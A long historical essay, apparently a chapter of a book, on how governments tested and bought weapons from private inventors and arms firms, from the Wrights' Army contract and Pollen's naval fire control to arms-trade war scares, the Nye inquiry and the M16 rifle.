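Personal connections brought the US Army back to the Wrights. The president of the Aero Club of America asked his brother-in-law, a congressman, to look into the Army's rejection, and the congressman wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt. Lieutenant Frank Lahm, who had met the Wrights in France, urged the Chief Signal Officer, Brigadier General James Allen, not to let another army get the invention first. Allen, who preferred airships, was sceptical. He told the Board that a bomb dropped from a fast aeroplane would probably land at least half a mile from its target.

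In December 1907 Wilbur told the Board that he could supply a machine for $25,000, an eighth of the original French price. On 23 December the Signal Corps invited bids from anyone. Air Force Magazine's *Signal Corps Specification, No. 486* reprints the terms, of which these mattered most:

- The machine had to carry two people, weighing about 350 pounds together, and enough fuel for 125 miles.
- It had to stay up for an hour under full control and land in a condition to take off again at once.
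- The target speed was 40 miles an hour, averaged with and against the wind. Each mile an hour above or below that changed the price by 10%, up to a limit of 44. The Army would reject anything slower than 36.
- Bidders had three attempts at the speed test and three at the endurance test, at their own expense and within 30 days of delivery.
- The Army would pay nothing until the machine passed, and the price included teaching two men to fly it.

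The Signal Corps had to set requirements without knowing how the machine worked, so it specified what the aeroplane must do and left the design to the bidder. It required drawings but promised not to show them to competitors. It asked for the right to use the machine it bought, but not for exclusive rights to the patents. The Wrights therefore got a contract before they had to demonstrate the machine, and the Army did not have to pay until it had seen the flights. The brothers could accept the low price because they had also changed their plans. They had held an American patent since 1906 and now hoped to earn their money from regular sales instead of one large payment for a secret.

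*The First Military Airplane* is only partly right that the Signal Corps tailored the terms to flights the Wrights had already made. The introduction to another reprint, *Signal Corps Specification No. 486*, points out that the Wrights had never carried a passenger, flown faster than 35 miles an hour, covered more than 24 miles in one flight or taught anyone else to fly.

The Wrights were more worried about the bond, which required the winning bidder to guarantee a sum equal to the full price. Wilbur Wright wrote to Octave Chanute in January 1908 that he could not see why this was needed, since the Army was paying nothing in advance. Chanute replied that the condition was unreasonable and advised him either not to bid or to ask for much more.

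A bond does, however, discourage people who doubt their own machines. Suppose it costs $5,000 to build and test an aeroplane, and the Army keeps the whole bond after a failure. A bidder who passes makes $20,000 and one who fails loses $30,000, so bidding pays only for someone whose chance of success is above 60%. Without the bond, a failed bidder loses only $5,000, so bidding pays at any chance above 20%. But the bond also deters honest inventors who are only half sure their machines will pass.

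More than 40 people responded, most of them cranks. Augustus Herring, a former associate of Chanute's, undercut the Wrights with a bid of $20,000, though nobody had seen him with an aeroplane. The Army owed nothing for a machine that never flew, so accepting a doubtful bid cost it little. It accepted three bids, according to a cable printed in Papers Past's *Flying Machines*. Only the Wrights' machine flew in the trials.

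Orville began flying at Fort Myer, Virginia, on 3 September 1908, and within about a week he had stayed up for more than an hour. On 17 September he took Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge up as a passenger. A propeller split, and a piece of it hit a rudder wire. The crash broke Orville's leg and several ribs and killed Selfridge, the first person to die in an aeroplane accident. The Army could have held the Wrights to their deadline, but it had already seen the machine fly well and gave them until the following summer.

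On 27 July 1909 Orville and Lahm flew for more than an hour. Three days later Orville flew Lieutenant Benjamin Foulois to Alexandria and back, about ten miles. The Signal Corps calculated the speed at 42 miles an hour, which earned a 20% bonus of $5,000. It accepted the aeroplane on 2 August and paid $30,000 in all.

The French sale also depended on performance. According to Wilbur Wright's letter to Chanute of April 1908, the brothers would receive 500,000 francs and half the founders' shares in a company if they made two flights of 50 kilometres, each within an hour.

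The Wrights had been right to worry about copying. Selfridge and the engine builder Glenn Curtiss both belonged to a rival team under Alexander Graham Bell. Other builders learned from the public flights of 1908, and in August 1909 the brothers sued Curtiss over their patent, in a case that occupied them for years.

### One aeroplane and no plan for it

Specification 486 does not say what the Army wanted an aeroplane for. The Wrights had suggested scouting, and Foulois had written a student thesis in 1907 about air fleets fighting ahead of the armies, but the Army had no doctrine for either. The Wrights trained two officers, as the contract required, and both soon returned to their own branches. In early 1910 the Army sent the aeroplane to Texas with Foulois, who had not yet flown alone and paid for some of the repairs himself. It was the only aeroplane the Army owned until 1911, when Congress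 first voted money specifically for military flying.

European armies bought aeroplanes later but did more with them. France used them as scouts in its manoeuvres of 1910, and Italy used them for scouting and bombing in Libya the next year. When war began in 1914, France and Germany each had well over a hundred military aeroplanes, while the US Army had only a handful, in a single squadron. The United States had no powerful neighbour to fear, so a small air service was defensible. But the Army also gave officers little reason to make a career of flying, an obstacle that Rosen's theory of innovation would predict.

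### Pollen and the Royal Navy

Arthur Pollen, who ran a British company that made typesetting machines, worked with a designer, Harold Isherwood, to build a secret system for aiming a battleship's guns at long range. He could not develop it without his customer, the navy. Brooks's *Dreadnought Gunnery and the Battle of Jutland* describes the dispute between its supporters and those of a rival system that grew out of proposals by a naval officer, Frederic Dreyer.

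Guns had to aim at where the enemy would be when the shell landed. Suppose two ships approach each other at a combined 40 knots and a shell takes 20 seconds to arrive. The range shrinks by about 450 yards in that time, so a shell aimed at the present range lands that far beyond the target. The range usually changes at a varying rate, so a fixed correction is not enough. If the ships' relative speed is *v*, and their relative motion makes an angle *θ* with the line between them, the range closes at *v* cos *θ* and the line turns at *v* sin *θ* divided by the range. As the line turns, *θ* changes, and so does the rate at which the range closes. Pollen and Isherwood's machine calculated both rates continuously. Its central part was a mechanical integrator, and a gyroscope corrected for the swing of the firing ship.

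Pollen needed warships for his experiments and gunnery officers to advise him, so he had to disclose a good deal early on. He gave Dreyer a paper on fire control in May 1905, presented his plans to a group of officers the following spring and sent Dreyer more papers that October. According to Brooks, Dreyer replied that even with the papers he could give no opinion, because "I have never seen your gear".

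For several years the Admiralty paid for some of Pollen's work and had an exclusive claim on the result. *Analog Superpowers* (Epstein, 2025), a lecture on the book of the same name, says the Admiralty also feared becoming dependent on a single supplier. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019) reports that budget cuts in 1907 ended a plan to fit an early version to half the fleet. It also reports that the Admiralty let the exclusive agreement lapse in 1912, which freed Pollen to sell abroad. Russia bought his system.

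In June 1913 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Navy, told Parliament that instead of Pollen's system the Navy would rely on "a more satisfactory one which has been developed by Service experts". According to Hansard, Pollen could publish the essential features of his system but not any service secrets he had learned from working with the Navy. After eight years of shared papers and trials, it was hard to say which ideas belonged to whom.

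Historians still disagree about whether Dreyer copied Pollen's system. Katherine Epstein, in an interview for the Hoover Institution's *Analog Superpowers* (2024), says he used his inside access to copy it, and did so badly. Brooks defends Dreyer against the charge of plagiarism and argues that Dreyer's equipment was better suited to battle. Oh (2025), reviewing *Analog Superpowers*, thinks the question is still open but believes Dreyer's defenders now face a formidable challenge.

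The Navy never tried the two systems side by side at sea, which could have settled one part of the dispute. Epstein suspects that the Admiralty expected Dreyer's to lose. A fair trial would also have required some agreement about how fleets would fight. In Epstein's account, Dreyer was content to solve an easier problem than Pollen. A cheaper system that solved the easier problem might have been good enough if battleships steamed on steady, roughly parallel courses, but it would have been much less useful if they turned often and closed at speed.

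The war did not provide the missing trial of Pollen's system. In the opening action at Jutland in 1916, British battlecruisers made at most eleven hits and took at least thirty-four. Several historians blame Dreyer's tables, and note that the *Queen Mary*, which shot best among the battlecruisers, carried Pollen's calculating clock. But she was only one ship with one part of the system, and she was sunk in the battle. Epstein thinks we cannot know whether the full system would have changed the outcome. She finds better evidence in the fact that gunnery experts later adopted major parts of Pollen's approach. According to an account of the historian Sumida's edition of his papers, Pollen's ideas lay behind standard British equipment from 1927. By then Pollen had received £30,000 for ideas that the Navy had used without his permission. In the 1930s he and Isherwood also sued the US Navy and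 its contractor Hannibal Ford in American courts, where the government invoked secrecy.

### The death ray

In 1924 a British inventor, Harry Grindell Matthews, said he had a ray that could stop engines at a distance. According to Airminded's *The death ray men*, newspapers said it could also kill people and explode gunpowder, and demanded that Britain buy it. Hansard records that on 22 May an MP asked the government to test the ray with a view to buying it before a foreign power did.

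The Air Ministry had been asking for a demonstration since February, and Matthews gave one on 26 May in his own laboratory with his own apparatus. He lit a lamp and stopped a small motorcycle engine from about 15 yards. The Ministry said in a statement, printed in Papers Past's *The "Death Ray"*, that its representatives could form no definite opinion of the device under those conditions. It then offered a test that did not require Matthews to explain how the ray worked. The Ministry would supply a similar engine and pay him £1,000 immediately if he stopped it. He would then give the government 14 days to consider further terms.

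Matthews refused. He said he had already given the demonstration he had agreed to, and would lose an offer from a French firm if he waited 14 days. Time reported that he flew to Paris just as process servers arrived at the airfield with an injunction from investors who claimed most of the rights. William Leach, a junior minister at the Air Ministry, told Parliament on 28 May that his department could reproduce everything Matthews had shown. Hansard also records him admitting that, without a proper test, the value of the ray "remains unexplored". Matthews never produced a working weapon.

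### How a conditional contract separates them

To a cautious official, the Wrights in 1906 looked much like Matthews in 1924. Both made claims far beyond anything the official had seen, would not perform on request, wanted a great deal of money and were talking to foreign governments. Matthews even had some advantages, since an MP recalled that the Admiralty had once paid him £25,000 for a way of steering vessels by wireless, and officials had at least seen his apparatus do something. A buyer can learn little from an inventor's secrecy alone, because the inventor may be protecting a real invention from being copied or hiding the lack of one.

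If a buyer offers a test that reveals only a device's performance, and pays if the device passes, an honest inventor loses most of his reason to refuse. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 inventors have a device that works. If 80% of them accept the test, and only 10% of the other 800 do, the buyer is left with 160 working devices and 80 faulty ones. The chance that a device works has then risen from 20% to 67% before any testing. With the pass rates assumed earlier for an independent trial, 95% for working devices and 10% for faulty ones, 152 working devices and 8 faulty ones pass, and the chance rises to 95%. Only about 5% of the inventors who refuse have a working device.

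Those 5% matter if the terms are bad. The Wrights had offered to forfeit everything if they failed, but they also turned down several contracts they thought unfair. Matthews may really have had a French offer that would soon expire, and £1,000 was little for a weapon that could bring down aircraft. His refusal was strong evidence against him, but not proof. It would have been stronger if the Ministry had dropped the 14-day condition, because he could not then have used the urgency of the French offer as an excuse.

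The test also has to resemble the intended military use. An aeroplane that carried two men for an hour could plainly be used for scouting. Stopping an engine at 15 yards would have shown that the ray was real, but an enemy aircraft would be thousands of feet away, and its builders could develop countermeasures. A June 1924 report in Papers Past says that government researchers had found their own ray that stopped engines and a screen that blocked it.

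## Arms firms, rival orders and the inquiries into them, 1907–1936

A government that cannot judge a weapon for itself can watch what its neighbours buy, so an arms firm has a reason to tell one country what another is buying, whether or not the news is true. In 1906 a British arms manager began warning his government that a German gun factory was expanding. The next year a German machine-gun manufacturer tried to get a Paris newspaper to report that France was ordering more guns. In the 1930s American and British investigators examined whether firms that used fear of rival countries to sell weapons had helped to cause wars.

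### DWM's letter to Paris

Deutsche Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken (DWM) made machine guns for the German army and had little or no competition at home. In 1907 it sent its Paris agent a short article saying that the French army had decided to speed up its purchases of machine guns and double the number. It told the agent to "leave no stone unturned" to get a popular French paper, preferably *Le Figaro*, to print it. German officials would then take the report for French news, and any extra guns they ordered would come from DWM. The quotation comes from a New York Times cable of April 1913, reprinted in *Sunday, April 21, 2013* (2013).

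Karl Liebknecht, a Social Democrat in the German parliament, the Reichstag, made the letter famous in 1913 during a campaign against a much bigger firm, Krupp. According to the historian Annelies Laschitza, who admires Liebknecht, the campaign began when a dismissed director of Krupp's Berlin office anonymously sent him copies of reports containing secrets from the War Ministry. Liebknecht asked the war minister to confirm that they were genuine, and investigators then seized 750 such reports. On 18 April 1913, as the Reichstag debated the largest expansion of the army since 1871, Liebknecht accused the arms firms of profiting from hatred between nations. He demanded that Krupp and DWM get no orders from the new budget and that the state take over the industry. The party's newspaper printed the DWM letter soon afterwards.

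An index to the Reichstag debates, Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Deutsche Munitions- und Waffenfabrik*, lists several mentions of the allegation in an earlier session, probably in 1911. A later index, Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Rüstungsindustrie, Waffen- und Munitionsfabriken, Panzerplattenfabriken, Schiffsbauunternehmungen usw*, suggests that the plan failed. According to its entry for a May 1914 debate, the letter went to a Herr von Brandenstein and nobody passed it on to *Le Figaro*. An index records only what speakers said, and they may have been defending the firm. But newspapers were already reporting that the plan had worked. A cable from the same month in Papers Past reports that Liebknecht accused both Krupp and the makers of Mauser rifles of "inducing leading organs of the French press" to help them.

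The letter is strong evidence of what DWM wanted, but it does not show that Germany bought any extra guns. Germany had good reasons to buy more, whatever *Le Figaro* printed. France was adopting a new machine gun in 1907, and German officers had just studied the heavy use of machine guns in the Russo-Japanese War.

The official response settled little. The Reichstag voted for a commission on arms contracts, but rejected a Social Democratic proposal to give it a court's powers to question witnesses and search premises. The government then refused to appoint Liebknecht to the commission, and his party withdrew. Two trials dealt with the leaks to Krupp, but the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner complained that the courts had never considered the link between the arms industry and the spreading of war scares.

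### How a report of a rival's order changes a decision

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to buy a new weapon, which costs 3. A state that has the weapon when its rival does not gains 2, before paying the cost. A state left without it when its rival has it loses 5. If both buy, neither gains an advantage and each has simply spent 3. These are one state's scores:

| | Rival buys | Rival does not buy |
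|---|---|---|
| Buy | −3 | −1 |
| Do not buy | −5 | 0 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival buys, buying scores an average of −3*p* − (1 − *p*), or −1 − 2*p*, and not buying scores an average of −5*p*. Buying is therefore better only when *p* is above one third.

A state that puts the chance at 20% expects −1.4 from buying and −1 from waiting, so it waits. If a report raises its estimate to 50%, it expects −2 from buying and −2.5 from waiting, so it buys.

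A false report that a rival is buying can also lead the rival to buy. Once the first state has bought, its rival is certain to lose 5 unless it buys too, so it also pays 3. Both states are then worse off than if neither had bought, and the seller has two orders. An official who later reviews the purchases will see that the rival did buy, and may conclude that the original report was right.

How much a report should change the estimate depends on its source. To justify a rise from 20% to 50%, the report must be four times as likely to appear if the rival is buying as if it is not. A salesman's claim should not change the estimate at all if he would say the same thing in either case, so DWM needed the report to appear in a French newspaper.

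Some governments would buy a weapon regardless of what they believed about their rival. If a government that bought when its rival didn't gained 4 instead of 2, buying would always be the better choice, and a planted story about the rival would make no difference. Sellers have the most influence over a government that would rather save its money but fears being left behind, and present claims about Chinese military AI work in much the same way.

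### Mulliner and the 1909 naval scare

Coventry Ordnance Works was a British firm set up to compete with Armstrong and Vickers in heavy naval guns. In May 1906 its manager, H. H. Mulliner, wrote to a general at the War Office that Krupp was greatly enlarging its works at Essen. Press Association's *Armoury of the World* quotes a similar letter of the same date, which the Admiralty received. That letter warned that Krupp would be able to make more heavy guns and mountings than the whole of Britain. Mountings, the machinery that carried and turned the guns, took longer to build than a battleship's hull, so they limited how quickly a country could complete a fleet.

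Mulliner had an obvious interest in larger British orders. Hansard records that, up to April 1909, the Navy had bought its 12-inch mountings only from Vickers and Armstrong's Elswick works. That July an MP complained that Coventry's valuable plant stood idle. At the Admiralty, Captain Henry Jackson had already written on Mulliner's 1906 letter that it would be desirable to confirm the news "from an unprejudiced source".

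According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, which draws on Admiralty files, the Admiralty already had its own sources on Krupp's expansion. Krupp let foreign officers tour its Essen factory, which was growing by about five acres a year. The British naval attaché, Philip Dumas, saw the building work in 1906 and 1907. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the head of naval intelligence noted that the letter merely confirmed what the attaché had been reporting.

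The scare began in October 1908, when a Berlin newspaper reported that Germany had already placed contracts for two battleships that it was not due to order until the following April. The new attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed the report. The Schichau yard at Danzig would not let him in, so the Admiralty relied on Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for Vickers. The yard turned Dawson away too, but he walked out on the rough ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship. Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, used in armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. That was about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

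Dawson's employer stood to gain at least as much from a naval race as Mulliner's did. Seligmann thinks the Admiralty trusted Dawson because he had been in the Navy. But Heath had raised the alarm first, and an Argentine commission that had visited the German yards also reported that work on one ship had started early.

The Admiralty used this information to predict how many dreadnoughts, the new type of large battleship and battlecruiser, Germany would have by the spring of 1912:

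| Estimate or outcome | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|
| Expected from the published programme | 13 |
| Expected if Germany had started ships early | 17 |
| Possible if it did so again the next year | 21 |
| Completed | 10 |

Britain expected to have 18 by then. The government asked Parliament for four new ships, with four more if necessary, and in July 1909 it decided to build all eight.

The Admiralty was right about the early contracts. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the German navy minister, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two ships to the yards the previous autumn, saying he had done so to get a better price. A shipyard could then start early to avoid dismissing workers, and Dumas had also attributed the early start to the yards' need for work. But neither ship entered service ahead of schedule. German yards took 36 to 40 months to finish a large warship, partly because the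 navy kept changing designs and because Krupp and its partner, which controlled the supply of armour, often delivered late. British officials had seen the impressive workshops but knew little about these delays. Even the forecast of 13, which assumed no early start, was too high.

Mulliner claimed much of the credit for the British response. In August 1909, after leaving the firm, he told *The Times* that the Admiralty had ignored his warning and kept it from the government, as the Otago Witness reported in *Extensions at Krupp's* (1909). In December he added that ministers had accepted his conclusions after interviewing him in February, according to the Gisborne Times (1909). *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, on Arming All Sides, a website critical of the arms trade, also gives him the main role but portrays him as a villain.

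Seligmann's evidence is hard to reconcile with that. Mulliner told the Admiralty almost nothing important that it did not know, and the attaché's reports on the ships caused the crisis. Mulliner may still have helped to persuade doubtful ministers in February 1909, but his own account of his importance is unreliable. His letters probably had more influence on the public, since they became an issue in the election of January 1910, after the government had decided on the eight ships. Coventry, meanwhile, replaced him with Reginald Bacon, who had recently been the Navy's director of ordnance.

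### The Nye Committee

By the early 1930s many Americans believed that arms manufacturers had helped draw their country into the First World War. The Senate appointed a committee of seven to investigate, chaired by Gerald Nye of North Dakota, and hearings opened in September 1934, according to the U.S. Senate's *Merchants of Death*. The committee could demand companies' private letters, so it learned much more about how salesmen worked than earlier investigators had.

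U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) finds that almost every American company it investigated had at times paid what amounted to bribes to foreign officials or their friends. It also describes many attempts to use one country's purchases to sell to another:

- After the First World War, Chile bought a considerable fleet from Vickers. The American firm Electric Boat sold submarines to Peru, Chile's rival, although its president had written that arms would not ensure a Peruvian victory and would tend "to bring conflict to a point".
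- A Vickers agent who had just sold Peru a large quantity of weapons boasted to the Peruvians that he would sell Chile twice as much, and more modern equipment too. This story comes from an agent of the gunmaker Colt, a competitor.
- When machine guns were scarce, a seller could press Bolivia to order quickly by warning that Paraguay would otherwise get them.
- Boeing's agent in China sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton, and reported that the sale was "quite a stimulant" to business with the rival government in Nanking.
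- While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of the Bath Iron Works, a shipyard in Maine, asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a story about a Japanese threat. The paper that first ran it had already discredited its source.

Only the last of these closely resembles DWM's plan. In the others, the salesmen mostly talked about real or likely sales, and several times the same industry supplied both sides. A firm that has sold to one country can truthfully tell that country's rival that it has bought. If the rival's government checked the report, it would find it accurate and might worry even more.

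The committee found no evidence that wars had started "solely because of the activities of munitions makers", but objected to leaving firms free to frighten nations into arming. In April 1936 it split over the remedy. According to Press Association's *Munition Makers*, Nye and three others wanted the government to take over the munitions industry, while the other three wanted closer supervision.

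The U.S. Senate report *Munitions Industry* (1936) doubts that any law could remove the profits from war. Officials would depend on the firms for information about costs and would be unable to seize factories whose owners refused their terms. The report also suggests a national vote on whether the government could conscript men to fight overseas.

Congress did not nationalise the arms firms, but in 1935 it passed the Neutrality Act, which banned arms sales to all countries at war, whether attackers or victims, and set up a board to license exports. Some companies failed to register. In January 1936 Nye accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of having misled Congress about the Allies' secret treaties, and furious Democrats cut off the committee's funding. Congress also refused in 1936 to limit sales of oil, copper and steel to countries at war. It lifted the arms ban in 1939 so that Britain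 and France could buy American weapons.

### The British Royal Commission

Britain appointed its own inquiry in February 1935 under Sir John Eldon Bankes, a retired judge. Its seven members had to consider whether Britain, alone or with other countries, should ban private companies from making and selling arms, according to British Official Wireless' *Arms Inquiry*. Unlike Nye's committee, the inquiry could not force companies to hand over their papers.

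Critics told the commission that arms firms created war scares to sell more weapons. They also argued that state factories would be more reliable, whether or not anyone had behaved badly. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014) describes evidence from Harry Pollitt, the Communist leader, who used League of Nations figures to show that Britain exported more arms than any other country. Pollitt also listed prominent people with links to arms firms, and controversially included Bankes. The commission also examined Mulliner's case, a quarter of a century after the scare.

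The commission reported in 1936 and advised against a state monopoly. United Press Association's *British Findings*, a press report from shortly before publication, gives two reasons: the state would need a special reserve of labour, and arms production would become a matter of party politics. It also says the commission saw no great abuse in private manufacture but wanted stricter control, including government direction of the whole industry in wartime. Anderson's *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry* emphasises the commission's criticism of the government for supervising arms exports too loosely.

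The British inquiry found no great abuse, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inquiry had not read the companies' letters. Nye's committee had read them, and it found British salesmen taking part in the same South American contests as the Americans.

The report also came out as Britain was rearming against Germany. In a question recorded in Hansard, the MP Philip Noel-Baker said the government was buying about £80 million of munitions a year, most of it from private firms. Ministers were unlikely to reorganise an industry they had just come to depend on so heavily. When the Commons debated the report in May 1937, an MP complained that the government should have carried out the proposals long before, but private firms kept their place in the rearmament programme.

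### "Merchants of death"

Helmuth Engelbrecht and Frank Hanighen made the phrase "merchants of death" famous with their 1934 book of that title. The book says that the war system created the arms industry, not the other way round. In the less careful popular version of the argument, arms firms spread fear, governments buy weapons because of it, and the weapons lead to war. The "merchants of death" idea still has supporters, and Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) presents Nye's inquiry as a model for a new one.

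Later historians have given governments a much larger role. David Stevenson's *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996) explains the European arms race before 1914 mainly by governments' reactions to diplomatic crises and to one another's military plans. Jonathan Grant's *Rulers, Guns, and Money* (2007), which covers smaller buyers from the Balkans to South America, describes governments with their own ambitions that could play suppliers off against one another. Many of these governments were already willing to buy, so sellers competed mainly over who got the order.

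Some of the best evidence for this view comes from arms dealers' complaints. When the American State Department helped to restore relations between Peru and Chile, a vice president of Electric Boat wrote to Vickers that the department's "pernicious activities" had slowed Peruvian orders. His worry suggests that salesmen could not create demand whenever they liked. Argentina and Chile had ended an earlier naval race by agreement in 1902, even though European yards were still building ships for them.

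But the firms sometimes influenced what governments wanted. *Armaments Firms, the State* argues that the Admiralty did not simply dictate terms to its suppliers before 1914, and that the two sides worked together more and more closely. Dawson, for example, helped to sell guns to the Navy and also supplied some of the intelligence it used to decide how many ships it needed. If an official asked for more battleships partly because of Dawson's reports, the demand was the government's own, but Vickers had helped to shape it.

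The archives are good evidence of what people intended and what they knew at a given date. They can also rule out some causes. The Admiralty's notes on Mulliner's letters, for example, largely rule out that he influenced its view of Krupp. The archives are much weaker evidence of what a government would have bought if a salesman had kept quiet. Many important exchanges also left little trace. Seligmann found that an attaché's report from Essen was missing, that Dumas probably delivered his first news of the early shipbuilding in conversation, and that only one memorandum survives from a contact Dawson had in Germany. No document like DWM's letter seems to survive from Zaharoff's submarine sales. Nye's committee withheld some names because it feared political upheaval in the countries concerned.

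The surviving letters can exaggerate a salesman's influence, because agents wanted their employers to think they had earned their commissions. American shipbuilders paid an agent, William Shearer, to work against the naval disarmament conference at Geneva in 1927, and he claimed credit when it failed. The shipbuilders clearly wanted it to fail, since they had $54 million of cruiser orders to protect. But the British and American governments already disagreed about how many cruisers each should have and how large the guns should be, so the conference could easily have failed without him.

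The sellers probably had more influence in South America and China than in London. The Admiralty had attachés who could check a rumour, though it still overestimated the German fleet. A small government with no one in the rival's capital might have to rely on a salesman's claims, and he might be bribing the officials who assessed them.

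## Weapons developed by companies in the Cold War and after: the AR-15, F-20 and Predator, 1955–2001

By the 1950s the American government paid for most of its weapons development. A company that spent its own money often competed with a government arsenal, or with a firm whose development costs the customer had already covered. Colt won such a contest with the AR-15 rifle, and Northrop lost one with the F-20 fighter. General Atomics had an easier time with the Predator drone, partly because the government had paid for an earlier version of the design and then abandoned it.

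### A rifle from outside the arsenal

In May 1957 the US Army adopted the M14, a rifle from its own Springfield Armory that fired a powerful 7.62 mm cartridge. ArmaLite, a small division of the Fairchild aircraft company, was working on a light rifle, the AR-15. Its designer, Eugene Stoner, used aluminium and plastic, and chose a bullet less than half the weight of the M14's. The AR-15 was only partly a private venture, because ArmaLite designed it to meet characteristics that some Army officers wanted in a light rifle. But ArmaLite had no order for it, and those officers did not run the ordnance corps, which developed the Army's small arms.

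The Army tested the AR-15 early, and the U.S. Army Infantry Board's *Evaluation of Small Caliber High Velocity Rifles* (1958) considers whether it could replace the M14. The ordnance corps remained opposed, as much because of its doctrine as because of the rifle. An article by the journalist James Fallows, reprinted in RallyPoint's *M 16 a bureaucratic horror story*, says the corps judged rifles by how well they hit targets 400 to 600 yards away. Fallows draws on Thomas McNaugher, a RAND analyst who wrote the main studies of the M16 and traced the M14 to the same belief in aimed fire. The AR-15 made more sense to people who expected soldiers to fire many rounds at short range, at an enemy they could barely see.

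Colt bought the rights to the AR-15 around the time M14 production began in 1959, according to Iannamico in Small Arms Review. With the Army committed to the M14, Colt's salesmen approached the Air Force. On 4 July 1960, at a party on a Maryland farm owned by Fairchild's former president, they handed an AR-15 to General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, and let him shoot watermelons with it.

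The bursting watermelon was poor evidence of the rifle's merits, but LeMay did need a new weapon for Air Force guards, who carried ageing carbines. The Air Force also ran its own tests that year. LeMay became chief of staff in 1961 and asked for 80,000 rifles. His superiors refused, but in 1962 the Air Force got permission to buy 8,500. Publicity releases helped to spread interest in the rifle. By May 1962 they had raised the question of whether the AR-15 should replace the M14, as Howe and Harrison (1962) told readers of a shooting magazine in *The First Colt AR-15 Rifle*.

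### The trial in Vietnam

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) ran the most influential test of the rifle under Project AGILE, through which it sought equipment suited to the war in Vietnam. After small firing demonstrations there in August 1961, Vietnamese commanders and American advisers asked for enough AR-15s to try in combat. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved 1,000, and ARPA bought them through Cooper-MacDonald, Colt's sales agent.

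ARPA's *Field Test Report, AR-15 Armalite Rifle* (1962) describes two tests. From February to July that year, selected Vietnamese units fought with the rifle, and their commanders and advisers filled in questionnaires about it. Other soldiers compared it with the M2 carbine for accuracy, ease of cleaning, rough handling, storage in the tropics and firing through brush. They fired about 80,000 rounds without breaking a part. An AR-15 with 220 rounds weighed 12 pounds, half as much as the older M1 rifle with as many rounds. The testers found nothing that needed fixing before adoption.

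ARPA had set out to learn whether the AR-15 suited Vietnamese soldiers better than the weapons they had, and these results were good evidence that it did. They were much weaker evidence about what the US Army should buy, because the testers compared the AR-15 with Second World War weapons, not with the M14. ARPA conceded that the combat evaluation was "somewhat subjective". Many readers were impressed by the claim that every confirmed casualty had died, even those hit in an arm or leg. That claim is also weak, because wounded guerrillas who escaped were hard to confirm as casualties.

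ARPA wanted Project AGILE to succeed, although it was not selling the rifle. Its influence is uncertain. Warbird Forum's *How the AR-15 became the M-16*, adapted from an official history of DARPA projects, says that the history probably exaggerates the agency's role because DARPA commissioned it.

That December, the U.S. Army's *Rifle Evaluation Study* (1962) reached the opposite conclusion, reporting an "exceptionally high number of malfunctions" and judging the AR-15 too unreliable for combat units. But the Army's inspector general later found that officials had tilted some of the tests in favour of the M14. McNamara had two contradictory official evaluations, each from an organisation that wanted a particular answer. He ended M14 production, and in 1963 the Army ordered 85,000 AR-15s, supposedly as a single purchase until something better was ready. FlightGlobal describes this as McNamara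 forcing an unwilling Army to buy the Air Force's rifle. The services called the rifle the M16.

### The powder and the jams

When an M16 fires, some of the gas behind the bullet travels back through a narrow tube and pushes the bolt open. The timing depends on the gas pressure, and any dirt in the gas ends up in the mechanism. The choice of powder therefore matters more than in a hand-operated rifle.

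The cartridges in ARPA's trial used a powder from DuPont. Manufacturers had trouble mass-producing this ammunition within the Army's limits on bullet speed and pressure, so in 1964 the Army switched to ball powder, which it already used in other cartridges. Ball powder raised the rate of fire from about 800 rounds a minute to as many as 1,000. The bolt now pulled on the empty case while it was still pressed against the chamber walls, and could tear through the rim and leave the case stuck. The powder also left more residue in the rifle.

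Colt warned that with ball powder, many of its rifles would fire too fast to pass the Army's acceptance test. The Army let Colt use the old powder for the test, and the rifles passed. The Army kept sending ball powder to Vietnam, and most soldiers never received ammunition loaded with the old powder.

The Army also left out the chrome plating that would have protected the chamber from rust, and sent too few cleaning kits. Many soldiers had heard that the rifle hardly needed cleaning. Lyman Duryea, who tested M16 prototypes for the Army before fighting in Vietnam, recalled that his first casualty there was a man whose rifle jammed after one shot. HistoryNet quotes him in a review of the book he wrote with another veteran, Bob Orkand.

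Soldiers and their parents wrote to Congress, and a House subcommittee held hearings on ten days between May and August 1967, according to the source list in *The AR-15 … the M-16*. In October the subcommittee blamed the change of powder for most of the malfunctions and said that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition's faults bordered on criminal negligence. By then the Army had begun to add a heavier buffer, which slowed the bolt, and it later plated the chambers. With these changes and better cleaning, the M16 became a reliable rifle, and the Army kept it for decades.

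The salesmen deserve some of the blame. They had promoted the rifle as easy to look after, and ARPA's testers agreed, so soldiers had less reason to expect trouble. The design was also sensitive to dirt and rust. But the Army and McNamara's office made the worst decisions, after the sale. ARPA had tested the rifle with a particular cartridge and fired 80,000 rounds without a broken part. Once the Army changed the cartridge, that result was no longer strong evidence that the rifle was reliable, and nobody repeated the trial before sending the rifle to war with the new cartridge.

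RAND's *Marksmanship, McNamara, and the M16 Rifle*, one of McNaugher's studies, treats the purchase of the M16 as a case of how large organisations adapt to innovation. The ordnance corps may have neglected the rifle because it had never wanted it, and officials who had opposed it had less reason to protect its reputation. They may also have simply applied their usual ammunition standards to an unusual rifle, which would have been enough to cause the jams.

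### Northrop's fighter without a buyer

By the 1970s Northrop had been very successful with the F-5, a cheap fighter that it mainly exported. *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark* (Martin and Schmidt, 1987) reports that 32 countries bought more than 2,600 of them. Northrop wanted to develop a successor and sell up to 1,500 of them. The company's chief executive, Tom Jones, wrote a one-page memo asking for a plane with 80% of the F-16's capability at half the cost.

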